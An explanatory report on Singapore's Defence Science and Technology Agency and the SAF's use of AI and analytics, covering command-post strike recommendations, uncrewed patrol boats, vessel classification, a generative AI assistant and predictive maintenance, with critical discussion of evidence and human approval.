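# Singapore's Defence Science and Technology Agency and AI and Data Analytics in the Singapore Armed Forces

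## DSTA's role and the aims of its AI work

The Defence Science and Technology Agency (DSTA) is a statutory board under Singapore's Ministry of Defence (MINDEF) that buys, develops and integrates technology for the Singapore Armed Forces (SAF). A statutory board is a public agency created by an Act of Parliament, with its own board of directors. DSTA's engineers work on submarines, fighter aircraft, armoured vehicles, buildings and software. Since the late 2010s they have also worked on artificial intelligence and data analytics, chiefly to help commanders interpret information and decide what to do, to predict when aircraft and ships will need repair, and to run airbases and camps with fewer people.

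The SAF has four services: the Army, the Navy (RSN), the Air Force (RSAF) and the Digital and Intelligence Service, whose work includes cyber defence. All four depend on National Service, the conscription system under which Singaporean men serve full time for two years and then remain liable for call-up. Singapore's falling birth rate motivates much of MINDEF's interest in AI.

### Origins and legal status

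Eight MINDEF departments merged to form the agency on 15 March 2000. The founding law, Singapore Statutes Online's *Defence Science and Technology Agency Act 2000* (2000), lists the departments, which covered procurement, equipment, research and development, medical research, land and estates, resource planning, and two kinds of computer systems. This range helps explain why one agency now buys warships, writes software and constructs buildings. Its work also extends beyond the military. *Two Awesome Decades of Defence Technology and Engineering*, the agency's twentieth-anniversary brochure, lists among its achievements a fever scanner that DSTA built with a local company in one week during the 2003 SARS outbreak.

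DSTA is legally separate from MINDEF but remains closely tied to it. Before a change of officials in September 2026, DSTA listed a MINDEF permanent secretary as chairman of its board and the Chief of Defence Force, the SAF's top officer, as a member. Roy Chan, previously a deputy chief executive, has been chief executive since 1 September 2026. MINDEF announced his appointment in *Change in Chief Executive of Defence Science and Technology Agency* (2026).

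### Who does what

The Defence Technology Community is MINDEF's name for DSTA, DSO National Laboratories and several technology offices inside the ministry. MINDEF's *DSTA-enhanced Command and Control System Boosts SAF Sense-Strike Capability* (2019) lists the members. One of those offices, the Future Systems and Technology Directorate, manages the research and technology requirements of the ministry and the SAF. DSO concentrates on research, and DSTA meets requirements by buying or engineering systems that soldiers can use.

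The difference between DSO and DSTA shows in the prizes they win. According to *Defence Technology Prize 2025 Team (Research & Development) Award Winner* (2025), MINDEF gave its team award for research to a DSO group that designs guided systems, and two team awards for engineering to groups that DSTA led. The division is not strict, since one of the DSTA-led groups included DSO staff.

The services bring the operational need, supply the people who will use the system, and test it in exercises. Some services now also write software. Tay Gek Peng, the RSAF's Chief Data Officer, founded the air force unit RSAF Agile Innovation Digital, or RAiD, in 2021 because software was arriving too slowly and the air force had few digital skills. Singapore Management University's *Fighter jets and feature flags* (2026), a summary of a case study, describes how RAiD shortened approvals and matched cybersecurity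 checks to the level of risk so that teams could update their applications often. DSTA is still involved, and its developers work with the air force's on some of the same applications. In *Singapore's DSTA leverages industry partnerships to advance emerging defence technologies*, Ng Chad-Son, Roy Chan's predecessor, told Nishanth P that DSTA places its engineers inside SAF units, at home and on exercises abroad, so that they can adjust new tools quickly.

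ST Engineering, Singapore's main defence contractor, is a commercial company outside the government structure. It builds and supplies systems under contract and often develops them jointly with DSTA.

### One project, from need to patrol

The Navy's uncrewed patrol boat, the Maritime Security Unmanned Surface Vessel, is one of the better documented joint projects. About 1,000 vessels a day pass through the waters the Navy has to watch. The Navy used to rely on shore sensors and crewed ships, and each of its Littoral Mission Vessels needs a base crew of 23. MINDEF's *Unmanned Surface Vessels to Enhance Maritime Security* (2021) describes a planned 17-metre boat that two people could operate remotely, which would free the larger warships for other missions farther out.

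Engineers from DSTA and DSO first collected data on how ships move through the Singapore Strait. They then designed an algorithm that detects likely collisions and steers the boat clear while following the international rules for preventing collisions at sea. After more than nine months of simulations, they installed it on the boats and went to sea with a safety crew aboard. DSTA's engineers also built the command, control and communications system that operators use to plan patrols and warn suspicious vessels. ST Engineering was the industrial partner.

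Proving the boat safe was difficult because there was no global standard for doing so. DSTA's *Making Waves in Maritime Security* (2025) explains that the agency and the Navy wrote their own testing framework, borrowed practices from other kinds of autonomous system, and asked outside defence and maritime experts to review the method. Patrols began in January 2025, nearly four years after MINDEF had declared the boats ready for fully autonomous sea trials. By then the Navy had acquired four boats and had three in operation, according to Shephard Media's *Singapore's navy starts naval patrols with uncrewed vessels*.

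MINDEF reported in *The Republic of Singapore Navy's Unmanned Surface Vessels Progressively Operationalised* that the algorithm completed over 12 million kilometres of simulated sailing without a collision. It equated this to 26 years of real-world testing, which corresponds to one boat running day and night at about 28 knots. The boats logged more than 1,000 hours of autonomous operation, or about six weeks, without anyone needing to intervene. Nearly all of the safety record is therefore simulated, and a simulation tests only the situations its builders put into it. MINDEF did not say how many of the 1,000 hours were patrols and how many were trials.

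### What the technical terms mean

In 2021 MINDEF called the boat's collision-avoidance system "Artificial Intelligence-driven", and in its later account called it "rules-based". Both labels can be correct, since engineers have long used "AI" for programs that follow hand-written rules, but a reader who associates AI with chatbots would understand them quite differently.

Data analytics means computing patterns, forecasts or recommendations from recorded data. It can be as simple as a dashboard that shows which trainees have passed which tests. Machine learning is a form of data analytics in which a program adjusts itself to fit many examples instead of following rules that someone wrote. DSTA's engineers used it to train software to find targets in drone video for a 2019 exercise. A large language model is a machine-learning system that has learned from text and can summarise or write it.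 In predictive maintenance, technicians service a part when data analytics suggests a coming fault, instead of at fixed intervals or after the part breaks.

Sensemaking is a military term for combining reports and sensor data into an account of what is happening and what matters. The Command and Control Information System (CCIS), the SAF's command post software, is designed for this. A decision support system also proposes or ranks options, but leaves the choice to a person.

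A helicopter planning tool that the RSAF was testing in October 2026 is an example of decision support. Two or three planners used to work out a route from paper maps, allowing for terrain, weather and the positions of troops. In the new tool, software agents each process one kind of data, and another layer combines their output into a draft plan that a human has to approve. Wong (2026) described the tool as AI-enabled in *RSAF trials new tools at Exercise Wallaby that significantly speed up mission planning*, but the tool's project lead said that machine learning was still to come. The team wants the system to learn from the routes that aircrews accept, change or reject.

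### What MINDEF wants from AI

The most consistent aim since 2018 has been to cope with a shortage of people. In that year's budget debate, Ng Eng Hen, then defence minister, said that even if Parliament offered more money in exchange for manpower, "we can't do it" (*Speech Transcript by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen*, 2018). Most of his examples reduced the need for people to do surveillance and inspection. Unmanned towers around Jurong Island would need up to a third fewer soldiers, drones would inspect damaged runways, and smart cameras would detect vessels behaving unusually. MINDEF said in its summary, *Committee of Supply Debate 2018* (2018), that the SAF would use AI, data analytics and unmanned platforms "to overcome resource constraints".

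Money is one of those constraints, and Ng spoke about it at length, but he did not attribute any of the savings he cited to AI. The SAF had saved about S$200 million the year before through innovation and better work processes, and a surveillance balloon cost S$29 million a year less than the alternative. The hope that technology would make National Service less tedious also came up in the same debate, and MINDEF listed trials of facial recognition, queue management and a chatbot called NS Buddy for young men about to enlist.

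By 2022 these aims had become a programme, and MINDEF announced in *Enhancing the SAF's Operational-Readiness and Servicemen's NS Experience through Digitalisation and Innovation* (2022) that the SAF would appoint a Chief Digitalisation Officer, who would report to the Chief of Defence Force. The officer would write the SAF's digital strategy, set priorities for digital spending, build up digital skills, and choose the metrics for judging progress. The plan aimed to speed up decisions through better sensemaking, keep more ships and aircraft ready for use, and reduce the time soldiers lose to administration in camps. The Navy's Fleet Management System, which monitors ships' condition from shore, was part of the effort to improve readiness. MINDEF gave rollout dates for many of the projects but set no public targets for the hours, people or money they should save, so outsiders cannot easily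 judge whether the plan succeeded.

Speed has become a more urgent theme since then. Zaqy Mohamad, Senior Minister of State for Defence, argued in February 2026 that drone swarms and hypersonic weapons cut the time to detect, decide and act to seconds, and that an air force without AI would fall behind. In the same address, *Speech by Senior Minister of State for Defence, Mr Zaqy Mohamad* (2026), he said that AI software was for "augmenting" humans, not replacing them. These two positions may conflict, because a person who has seconds to approve a machine's proposal may not be deciding very much. MINDEF's senior civil servant, Joseph Leong, treated this as an open problem in July. In *Opening Remarks by Permanent Secretary (Defence), Mr Joseph Leong* (2026), he said that machines "cannot carry responsibility" and asked how armed forces should design for accountability as they automate more.

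The current defence minister, Chan Chun Sing, restated the manpower constraint in his budget speech of 27 February 2026. In *Speech by Minister for Defence, Mr Chan Chun Sing* (2026), he added that unmanned platforms still need people, though different ones, which bears on many claims about saving labour. He prefers to call these platforms "remotely piloted". One of his rules for defence spending is to count the manpower a system will need over its whole life as well as its price. Ng expected spending to rise roughly with inflation, by 3 to 4% a year, whereas Chan expected it to keep pace with GDP and was prepared to go higher. Chan gave no results for any analytics programme.

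Chan did give a figure in August, when a member of parliament, Neo Kok Beng, asked how many innovation laboratories the SAF had and whether National Servicemen could work in them. In his answer, *Written Reply by Minister for Defence Chan Chun Sing to Parliamentary Question* (2026), he said that QualiFly, a RAiD application that replaced paper training records for Air Force Engineers, who maintain aircraft, had cut their qualification time from six months to four. Two months is a twelfth of a conscript's two-year term, so the saving matters for manpower as well as morale. The university's summary describes a larger drop, with deployment time falling "from months to weeks". The two claims are probably compatible, because QualiFly lets engineers start on single tasks as soon as they have passed them, well before they qualify in full. Chan's figure is safer to quote. Neither source attributes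 the gain to machine learning.

### The public record and its limits

Nearly everything known about these programmes comes from people with a stake in them. MINDEF issues fact sheets, often timed to the budget debate or a large exercise. Companies announce partnerships, as Boeing (2018) did when it began joint research with DSTA on data analytics. Journalists visit exercises and report what the project teams tell them. Chan told Parliament in February that the SAF does not disclose every capability and chooses when to announce its acquisitions. When no result is published, the project may have failed, the result may be secret, or nobody may have measured it.

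The figures that do appear are of three kinds, and they deserve different amounts of trust.

- A projection is a benefit that officials expect. Ng's "up to a third" fewer soldiers for the Jurong Island towers was a projection, because the Army had yet to build them.
- A trial result is a benefit that someone measured in a test. The helicopter planning tool cut planning from two hours to 20 minutes, but crews had used it on only five flights, and its developers were changing it between them.
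- A result in regular use is a benefit measured in routine service, such as the two months that QualiFly saved.

Some claims include no figures. The citation for one of the 2025 engineering prizes says that a DSTA-led system using large language models to analyse information provides "faster insights" and is "deployed in operations". This shows that the SAF uses the system, but not how much faster anyone works.

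There is little outside scrutiny of this work. Parliamentary questions produce some facts, but not always the ones members ask for. Chan told Neo that all four services had innovation units but did not say how many laboratories there were. The university case study comes from outside the ministry, but its summary quotes only RAiD's founder. DSTA and its suppliers cannot count as independent checks when they praise each other. Mervyn Tan, who ran the agency from 2021 to 2024, became head of ST Engineering's defence business in June 2025. Such moves are not surprising in a small country with one large defence contractor.

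Any public criticism has mostly concerned pace. At DSTA's 25th anniversary dinner in September 2025, Senior Minister Lee Hsien Loong urged the agency to deliver systems as fast as technology now changes (Mothership, 2025). A few weeks later, Michael Raska, a scholar at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, discussed the speech in *In a world rushing for arms, Singapore must 'outsmart the queue'* (2025). He argued that the country has to rethink how it acquires and develops military technology because suppliers are fragmented and queues for weapons are long. Raska was writing about procurement as a whole. Outsiders have barely examined in public whether the AI tools work as MINDEF describes.

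## AI and analytics for commanders and maritime surveillance

The SAF developed CCIS, its command post software, with DSTA. It uses the software at Exercise Forging Sabre, a strike exercise that it runs every two years. Recent editions took place in Idaho, over a training area more than 20 times the size of Singapore. MINDEF has explained the main steps of CCIS in some detail but has published almost no measurements of how well it performs.

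### From sensor data to a commander's choice

CCIS first combines reports from sensors into one picture, which shows where the enemy is and which aircraft, launchers and drones are free. At Forging Sabre, the sources include the Heron 1 (a long-range drone that films from high altitude), smaller drones that fly lower and closer to the target, and commandos and other observers on the ground.

The system then generates options for a strike. According to MINDEF's *SAF Harnesses Artificial Intelligence and Data Analytics* (2021), algorithms match weapons to targets and estimate how each option would perform on measures such as timeliness and survivability. MINDEF did not define these terms, but timeliness presumably means how soon the weapon would arrive, and survivability how likely the aircraft and its crew would be to return. Shephard Media's *Singapore tests AI-powered command system* describes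 a hexagonal graph showing the considerations for each option. The shape suggests six measures, though MINDEF named only two.

A commander would want to see the measures separately because each option may be better on some and worse on others. Suppose a drone finds an enemy vehicle. A rocket launcher in range could hit it soonest and put no pilot at risk, but the vehicle might drive off before the rocket lands. A fighter would take longer and expose its crew, but could follow the vehicle. The commander decides what matters most and orders the strike. If a more urgent threat appears, the commander can also divert an aircraft already on a mission, and either send it back afterwards or give its first target to another aircraft.

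DSTA's engineers built the part that recommends options from data on what each weapon or aircraft can do, the terrain, and the exercise scenarios. Sim Jian Ping, who led the team, said in DSTA's *Forging Ahead* (2021) that the SAF's help in understanding its procedures had allowed the engineers to "codify" them. This sounds at least partly like writing rules by hand. Matching weapons to targets is also an optimisation problem that a computer can solve without machine learning. MINDEF calls the whole system AI, which is defensible, but it has not said how much the recommendations depend on machine learning.

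Before the 2021 exercise, the engineers tested CCIS on a digital twin, a virtual copy of the command post in a DSTA laboratory. Commanders told them afterwards that they had confidence in the system. However, the team had built the recommendations partly from the exercise's own scenarios, so success at the exercise would be weak evidence of how the system would perform against an enemy who does something the scenarios left out.

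### Changes at Forging Sabre, 2019 to 2025

MINDEF gives different dates for CCIS. *Ex Forging Sabre 2023* (2023) says the command post first used the system in 2021, but *Exercise Forging Sabre 2025* (2025) lists a "baseline" CCIS at the first exercise in 2005. The name probably covers several generations of command software, and the AI functions are recent.

Two of those functions appeared in 2019. One was the target detection software from the previous section, which marks possible targets on the Heron 1's video so that an operator does not have to search every frame. MINDEF explained at the time that the other, Target Look-Ahead, predicted where a moving vehicle would be by analysing the terrain and the vehicle's possible routes. A vehicle travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers more than 800 metres in a minute, so a weapon aimed at its last known position will probably miss. Both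 tools gave commanders information about the target, and the 2021 recommendations added options for what to do about it.

The 2023 upgrades let CCIS show commanders where a strike would cause limited collateral damage and better estimate that damage. It could plan strikes on several targets in one mission, account for live weather, and warn when flight paths might conflict. The Digital and Intelligence Service and the Defence Technology Community had also developed new computer vision models to detect and classify objects in the Heron 1's video. Another module planned where to send the drones. By 2023, software helped direct the sensors, interpret their video, propose strikes and estimate damage, so an early error could carry through to the later steps. For instance, if the vision model misclassified a civilian lorry as a launcher, later modules could plan a strike on it.

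RAiD, the air force's software unit, took part in Exercise Forging Sabre for the first time in 2025 and modified applications on site with DSTA's engineers. Army Recognition's *How US and Singapore Forging Sabre exercise forges quicker sensing* reports that they sent out updates during missions to fix a bug or add a function. MINDEF calls this approach "Software as a Capability". In an interview for de Souza (2025), *Ex Forging Sabre Ramps Up Use of Unmanned Assets*, the exercise director, Brigadier-General Teo Soo Yeow, named this approach and the wider use of commercial drones as the exercise's two new features. DSTA had fitted one of the drone types with a module that let a single operator manage a swarm.

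The practice spread later that year to Exercise Wallaby, the SAF's annual exercise in Australia. DOTC, an SAF software team, sent engineers and an interface designer there for the first time and placed them next to intelligence analysts (DOTC, 2025).

Working this way makes sense because engineers in an office cannot foresee everything that goes wrong in the field. DSTA had learned this in 2021, when a prototype strike application behaved unexpectedly and its team had to troubleshoot it immediately so that live missions could go ahead. But there is little time to test an update written during a mission, which matters much more for an estimate of collateral damage than for the colour of a button. MINDEF has not said which kinds of change the teams could make on the spot. Its fact sheets on the four exercises also contain no detection rates, false alarm rates or times from sighting to strike.

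### The Exercise Wallaby trials of 2026

Developers gave figures for two tools the RSAF tested at Exercise Wallaby in 2026. The exercise involved about 6,000 people and was the largest the SAF had conducted overseas on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Exercise Wallaby 2026* (2026).

The first, the Helicopter Decision Support System, is the route planner from the previous section. In a trial of only five flights, it cut planning time from two hours to 20 minutes. Major Ho Leong Hock, one of the developers, told Wong that slow planning sometimes made pilots miss the best period for a mission and fly in worse conditions.

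It is hard to tell how much of the saving comes from AI. The planners used to work on paper, so any program that held all their data in one place would have saved some of those two hours, even if a person still drew the route. A better test would compare the tool with planners using digital maps and ordinary route-planning software, and would have pilots judge the routes without knowing which method produced them. Wong reports neither comparison. AI may well account for much of the saving, since the tool drafts the plan instead of only displaying the data.

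Its developers describe the tool as a "white-box" system, meaning that people can see how it arrived at a route. Lieutenant-Colonel Cai Weijun, the project lead, named machine learning as the immediate priority, but this could reduce that transparency because a learned preference is often harder to explain than a written rule. The system is meant to learn from crews' choices, so if crews often accept mediocre routes because they are in a hurry, it will learn to propose more of them.

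The second tool, Digitally-Aided Close Air Support (DACAS), shortens the exchange between ground troops and the people who control air strikes. The two sides work through a 12-step checklist, which includes judging the strike's likely effect, checking that the aircraft can fly in and out safely, and reading back coordinates. They used to do this by voice. Hills could cut off the signal, and a pilot who misheard a digit had to keep checking with the ground until their numbers matched. DACAS sends the information digitally and takes friendly and enemy positions from the Battlefield Management System, the SAF's software for tracking forces on the ground. The time to call a strike fell by 50% to 80%.

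Almost all of that gain seems to come from replacing speech with data. Nothing in Wong's description of DACAS requires AI, and the developers' next planned improvements are to the display, so the result should not count as evidence that AI speeds up air strikes. The percentage is also hard to interpret because the developers did not say how long a request used to take or how many requests they timed. They also did not report how often coordinates were still wrong. That error rate would be worth publishing alongside the speed, because Lieutenant Tan Yao Bin, an Apache helicopter pilot, complained mainly about errors in the old voice procedure.

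### Sensemaking in the Singapore Strait

Maritime surveillance usually involves spotting one suspicious vessel among many ordinary ones. DSTA's engineers and other defence scientists built the National Maritime Security System for this purpose. According to *Innovation with a mission* (2017), an article in the SAF magazine *Pioneer*, agencies were using the system daily, and it let them monitor more than 1,500 commercial vessels. It automatically linked related pieces of information, which operators had spent much of their time doing by hand.

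In 2018, the Navy-led Singapore Maritime Crisis Centre was developing another sensemaking system, which combined data from government agencies with open sources. MINDEF's *Smart Defence Initiatives by the Republic of Singapore Navy* (2018) describes cases in which the centre's analysts used such data to check a ship's voyage and its crew's "pattern of life", meaning their usual habits and movements, for signs of a threat. Other agencies then inspected suspicious ships and in some cases refused entry to particular crew members. An odd port call that might mean nothing by itself could justify an inspection if the ship also had an unusual crew.

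The analysts also studied past smuggling cases with the Police Coast Guard to find which types of vessel were most likely to be involved, so that officers could better choose which ones to inspect. A known weakness of this method is that past cases include only smugglers who were caught. If officers then inspect mostly the same types of vessel, they will find more smuggling there and less elsewhere, whatever the true pattern is. A small share of random inspections would correct for this, though MINDEF did not say whether the Coast Guard does any.

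In a separate project in 2018, the Navy was working with DSTA and DSO on software to classify vessels in video footage and flag anything unusual. The software was still in development, but MINDEF expected it to save about 30% of manpower by letting people who had been scanning screens do more demanding work.

The most recent detailed account, Rahmat's *DSTA, Singapore navy develop AI-powered vessel-classifying tool*, describes a system that DSTA demonstrated on 16 September 2025. The system combines camera images with signals from the automatic identification system (AIS), the transponders that ships use to broadcast their identity and position. The cameras provide a check on AIS, because a crew can switch off its ship's transponder or make it send false data. DSTA engineers and Navy experts labelled thousands of images of vessels, from large tankers to small boats, and trained the software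 to infer a vessel's class from its length and other visible features. This is machine learning in the ordinary sense, unlike much of what DACAS does.

The software classifies a vessel in less than a second, whereas a person can take up to 20 seconds. This saves a modest amount of time. If about 1,000 vessels pass in a day, an operator would need at most about five and a half hours to classify each of them once. The alerts are probably more useful. Operators no longer have to watch everything, because the system alerts them only when it detects an anomaly, such as a vessel lying alongside a tanker in what could be an illegal transfer.

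The same feature also creates the main risk, because nobody may look at an anomaly that the software misses. The most important number is the rate of missed anomalies, followed by the rate of false alarms, because false alarms lead operators to ignore the system. DSTA gave Rahmat neither figure, and did not say whether the Navy had achieved the 30% saving or had put the new classifier into daily use.

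### Gaia and the work with Mistral

DSTA announced Gaia, short for Generative AI Assistant, on the day of the vessel demonstration. Gaia uses large language models to find information and to write reports and analysis for staff in MINDEF and the SAF. For example, it can give them quick answers to policy questions (Ng Wei Kai, 2025, *New Gen AI tool accelerates workflows across Mindef, SAF*). DSTA conceived and developed it in 2023.

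DSTA can switch Gaia between several models and pick whichever suits the task, which also protects it if a supplier withdraws or falls behind. But models make different mistakes, so each switch requires new tests. DSTA said it would keep tuning Gaia with real data until it could support daily decisions and operations. It published no figures for how many people use Gaia, how much time they save or how often its answers are wrong. A false sentence does considerably more harm if it reaches a commander as intelligence than if it appears in a draft report that someone checks.

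MINDEF, DSTA and DSO also want to use language models to help with military planning. In March 2025 they announced a partnership with Mistral, a French AI company, to develop models for sensemaking and decision support. Mission planning is one of the intended uses (Mistral, 2026). The partners agreed to fine-tune Mistral's existing models, or train them further on selected material, and to build new ones with a "mixture-of-experts" design. Such a model contains many sub-networks but uses only a few for each piece of text, so it needs less computing power than its size would suggest. AI Singapore, a national research programme, helps with local languages and context.

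As part of their partnership, DSO and Mistral built a multilingual model that DSO can run entirely on its own premises. DSO wanted to work without depending on an outside vendor, and it used the project partly to learn how to train such models itself. Mistral's *Building sovereign defense AI* reports that the model leads its class on tests of Southeast Asian languages and is good enough for DSO's operational uses. Skill in Malay or Thai would help an analyst with foreign documents, but it is little evidence that a model can plan a mission, and neither partner has published a test of planning.

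DSTA and Mistral have since extended their work to AI agents, which are programs that use digital tools to carry out multi-step tasks, and to models that help drones navigate using camera images and spoken or written instructions. The work, which Mistral announced while Ng Chad-Son still headed DSTA, includes research on how to evaluate, monitor and govern agents. Agents complicate human approval because they may take dozens of small actions between checks, whereas a person can read a draft plan before anyone acts on it.

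### Human approval and the pull of a recommendation

According to MINDEF, its tools leave the final choice to a person. Commanders choose among the strikes that CCIS proposes, and a human must approve each helicopter plan. The ministry's general principles for military AI, which date from 2021, are less specific than these product descriptions. *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law* (2025), by the Dutch think tank HCSS, notes that MINDEF called them "preliminary".

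In a submission to the United Nations, Singapore explained what the four principles mean:

- Responsible: each system needs a well-defined purpose, and both its developers and its users answer for the outcomes.
- Reliable: developers should test a system to a level that fits its use, and keep unintended bias low.
- Robust: designers should prepare for cyberattacks and for attempts to fool the AI, and document the development process well enough to help explain the results.
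- Safe: a system should not endanger the people and equipment around it.

None of the four requires a human to approve a strike. Responsibility for outcomes comes closest, but a commander can be responsible for a system that acts without approval. Singapore has also endorsed international texts on military AI, including the 2024 Blueprint for Action. In *Remarks by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen* (2024), Ng, then defence minister, described the Blueprint as practical guidance on safeguards and on keeping responsibility for what AI systems do. DSTA was developing ways to verify and validate autonomous systems in 2025, according to GovInsider's *Singapore's defence sector sees more coordinated efforts in AI and cybersecurity* (2025).

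Officials have become more openly worried about autonomy. On 20 July 2026 Joseph Leong, MINDEF's permanent secretary, told a dinner for defence officials and experts that technology was turning from a tool into "an actor in its own right". He spoke mainly about cyber operations, where AI agents already hunt for malware and search millions of log entries by themselves. But he also raised the military's use of agents for highly consequential actions, "including lethal tasks", and said senior officials and commanders could not leave the matter to their IT teams. He did not announce a rule on human approval.

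People tend to accept a machine's suggestions without checking them enough, which can make their approval meaningless even when they have time to decide. Psychologists call this automation bias, and it is likely to be worse when people are busy. MINDEF promotes CCIS for those conditions, as a way to relieve soldiers' mental workload when unexpected threats appear. The software also shapes the choice before the commander sees it. A commander is unlikely to pick a strike that CCIS did not list, and has little to check a survivability estimate against if the same system produced it.

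CCIS shows commanders several options and the trade-offs between them, which should encourage more thought than a single instruction to accept or refuse. Relief from routine work could also give them more time for the hard part of the decision. The fair comparison is with commanders working without the software, who also make mistakes under pressure and may overlook good options.

The SAF could measure whether commanders exercise judgement by counting how often they reject the option that scores best, and by planting a bad recommendation in some exercises to see who notices. MINDEF has published no such results for CCIS. The helicopter team may be the first to have suitable data, because its plan for machine learning depends on recording how aircrews respond to each proposed route.

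## Predictive maintenance of aircraft and ships

Data analytics should be easier to test in maintenance than in command, because engineers can open a pump and check whether the software was right. The SAF has been trying to predict faults in ships and aircraft since at least 2018. MINDEF, DSTA and their suppliers have often described this work and promised several benefits, but the only measured result comes from a drone system that the Army's maintenance formation designed in-house.

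### From a sensor reading to a spare part

Aircraft record more data than anyone can read. In a student project at the National University of Singapore (2019), the recorder stored about 900 parameters every second, or more than three million readings per hour of flight. The students split each flight into phases, studied only the cruise, and used engineering knowledge to cut the parameters to 10. For instance, a faulty fuel pump should affect fuel flow and pressure, so those readings are worth keeping.

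Sensor readings are much more useful when engineers can match them to repair records, which show what broke and when, but those records take work to prepare. In 2021, 13 teams of DSTA staff spent two months analysing maintenance data from the Navy's Littoral Mission Vessels. A member of the winning team said in DSTA's *Delving Deeper into Data Analysis* (2021) that the team spent much of its time cleaning up and visualising the data.

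Software can then detect anomalies or forecast failures. Anomaly detection compares a machine with its own normal behaviour and raises an alarm when the two differ. A failure forecast estimates when the machine will need attention. *A study on predictive analytics application to ship machinery maintenance* combined the two for one engine on a commercial ship. Someone had to intervene if the engine's exhaust exceeded 520°C. The study modelled the exhaust temperature from the engine's running hours and load, and projected when it would cross the limit, so that the crew could schedule maintenance just in time. It also used a chart that adds up small departures from the expected temperature, so an exhaust that runs a few degrees too hot every day would trigger a warning well before it reached 520°C.

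An engineer still has to decide whether to inspect the machine now, watch it, or replace a part at the next convenient stop. If the part takes three weeks to arrive and the warning comes two weeks before the failure, the machine will be out of action for at least a week unless someone has already ordered a spare. The engineer also has to record what the inspection found, because if technicians replace a suspect part without examining it, nobody learns whether the alarm was right and the model cannot improve.

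### What false alarms and missed faults cost

A good detection rate does not guarantee a saving, because most alarms can still be false. In a hypothetical example, software checks a type of pump 1,000 times, and 20 of those checks come shortly before a fault. The model catches 18 of the 20 (90%), but it also wrongly flags 49 of the 980 healthy checks (5%). Engineers therefore receive 67 alarms, of which only 18 (27%) are real.

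The model's overall accuracy is 94.9%. Because faults are so rare, software that never raised an alarm would be 98% accurate but useless. A single accuracy figure from a supplier is therefore weak evidence that its software can detect faults.

The 67 alarms are worth having only if catching faults early saves more than the inspections cost. To use invented figures again, inspecting a pump after an alarm might cost S$2,000, a planned repair S$10,000, and a breakdown S$50,000. Catching a fault early then saves S$40,000, so the 18 catches save S$720,000. Subtracting S$134,000 for the inspections leaves S$586,000. If a breakdown costs only S$15,000, the catches save S$90,000, which is S$44,000 less than the inspections cost.

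Engineers can also make the model stricter, so that it raises fewer alarms and misses more faults. If the stricter setting catches 14 faults and raises 10 false alarms, the results are:

| Cost of a breakdown | Sensitive setting: 18 real, 49 false alarms | Strict setting: 14 real, 10 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| S$50,000 | Saves S$586,000 | Saves S$512,000 |
| S$15,000 | Loses S$44,000 | Saves S$22,000 |

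The sensitive setting is better for the pump whose failure is expensive, and the strict setting is better for the other pump. For armed forces, errors also have consequences that are hard to price. A missed fault can kill a crew, and a false alarm can ground a fighter when a squadron needs it.

The calculation assumes that without the model every fault would have become a breakdown, but fixed servicing already prevents some breakdowns. A navy that services its pumps often may gain most from skipping unnecessary work, although any fault the model misses is then more dangerous because the servicing that might have caught it has been dropped.

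### The Navy's ships

In 2018 the Navy serviced equipment on its ships on a pre-planned schedule and repaired other defects as they appeared. It was also testing a way to predict defects in its frigates' diesel generators from vibration, temperature and engine-health data, so that crews could act before they occurred. MINDEF projected that this would save S$1 million a year, or about S$167,000 a ship if the projection covered all six frigates, and saw potential to adapt the method for other systems. It did not explain how it made the projection and has not reported whether the Navy saved the money.

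Some version of the Navy's Fleet Management System, which the Navy developed with DSTA, was in use by June 2021. MINDEF's *Enhancing Operational Readiness of the RSN* (2021) described the system as already combining data from ships to refine their maintenance. Before a long deployment, the analysis helped the Navy choose extra checks, decide what preventive maintenance each shipboard system needed, and pick the spares to take aboard. The choice of spares probably matters most to a ship that is weeks from home. MINDEF said the work had improved readiness for long deployments but gave no figure.

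A year later MINDEF described a more ambitious system, mostly in the future tense. Ships would send data on the health of their combat systems and machinery to shore, where staff would monitor the whole fleet and forecast faults. Crews would adjust their maintenance during the deployment. The system would also work out how quickly ships used parts, so that staff could prepare parts in advance. It would also support "mission support analytics", which MINDEF did not explain.

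The Navy most likely first used the system to prepare ships for deployment and planned to add continuous monitoring later. The frigates will have to wait for at least part of the system. Shephard Media's *Singapore's Formidable-class frigates contracted for upgrade* reports that ST Engineering will upgrade all six, that the upgraded ships will incorporate the Fleet Management System, and that the first should be finished from 2028, ten years after the generator trial on the same class.

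The Navy was also testing sound-based maintenance in 2022. The trial used machine learning to pick out abnormal sounds, as experienced engineers can often hear that something is wrong with a machine before they know why. MINDEF expected the algorithms to eventually become part of the Navy's fleet management.

Groundup.ai, a company that sells sound sensors for machinery, has since named the Navy as a customer. In *Why Predictive Maintenance Isn't Enough*, its chief executive, Leon Lim, described three cases in September 2025. The sensors detected a starter motor gear that was failing to retract, which engineers confirmed, and a blockage in an air compressor. In the third case, the software detected slight resistance in a generator. The team found that it was not critical and trained the software to give it a low priority. This spares the crew an unnecessary alarm, though they would want one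 if the resistance grew.

Lim wrote that every compressor in the fleet is now protected against the same blockage, but one example is weak evidence for that. The article is a supplier's account and includes no figures for false alarms, missed faults or costs. MINDEF did not name the supplier in its 2022 trial, so this may be a separate project.

### Aircraft and their manufacturers

DSTA worked on predictive maintenance with the companies that built the aircraft. It signed its first agreement with Boeing in February 2018, to develop algorithms that would detect failures early and help diagnose them, according to DSTA's *Tapping Data Analytics to Enhance Aircraft Ops* (2018). The first project, in June, was a tool to analyse flight and maintenance data from the RSAF's F-15 fighters and AH-64 Apache helicopters. The partners would use the findings to develop predictive algorithms (ASDNews,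 2018). DSTA's work with Airbus began in July with 3D-printed spare parts for the A330 Multi-Role Tanker Transport, which refuels other aircraft in flight, and the two agreed to work on predictive maintenance next (Airbus, 2018).

Many of the later agreements covered data exchange. In February 2022, DSTA signed agreements with Boeing and Airbus to build data pipelines, which are secure links for exchanging fleet and supply-chain records. According to a DSTA spokesperson in *DSTA signs data analytics accords with Boeing and Airbus* (Grevatt, 2022), the agency would exchange data with each company separately, starting with the A330 tanker and the F-15SG, Singapore's version of the F-15. Boeing still described predictive maintenance for the F-15SG as a goal four years after its first agreement.

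In July 2022, Airbus added the H225M helicopter, with a link that would carry maintenance data automatically between the RSAF's computers and its own (Airbus, 2022). The company said the RSAF would be its helicopter division's first military customer for the service. Finally, DSTA (2023) announced a broad agreement with Lockheed Martin that included a data link for aircraft such as the F-16, and in February 2024 the two sides agreed to implement it. Lockheed Martin (2024) expected lower costs and better availability but gave no figures for either.

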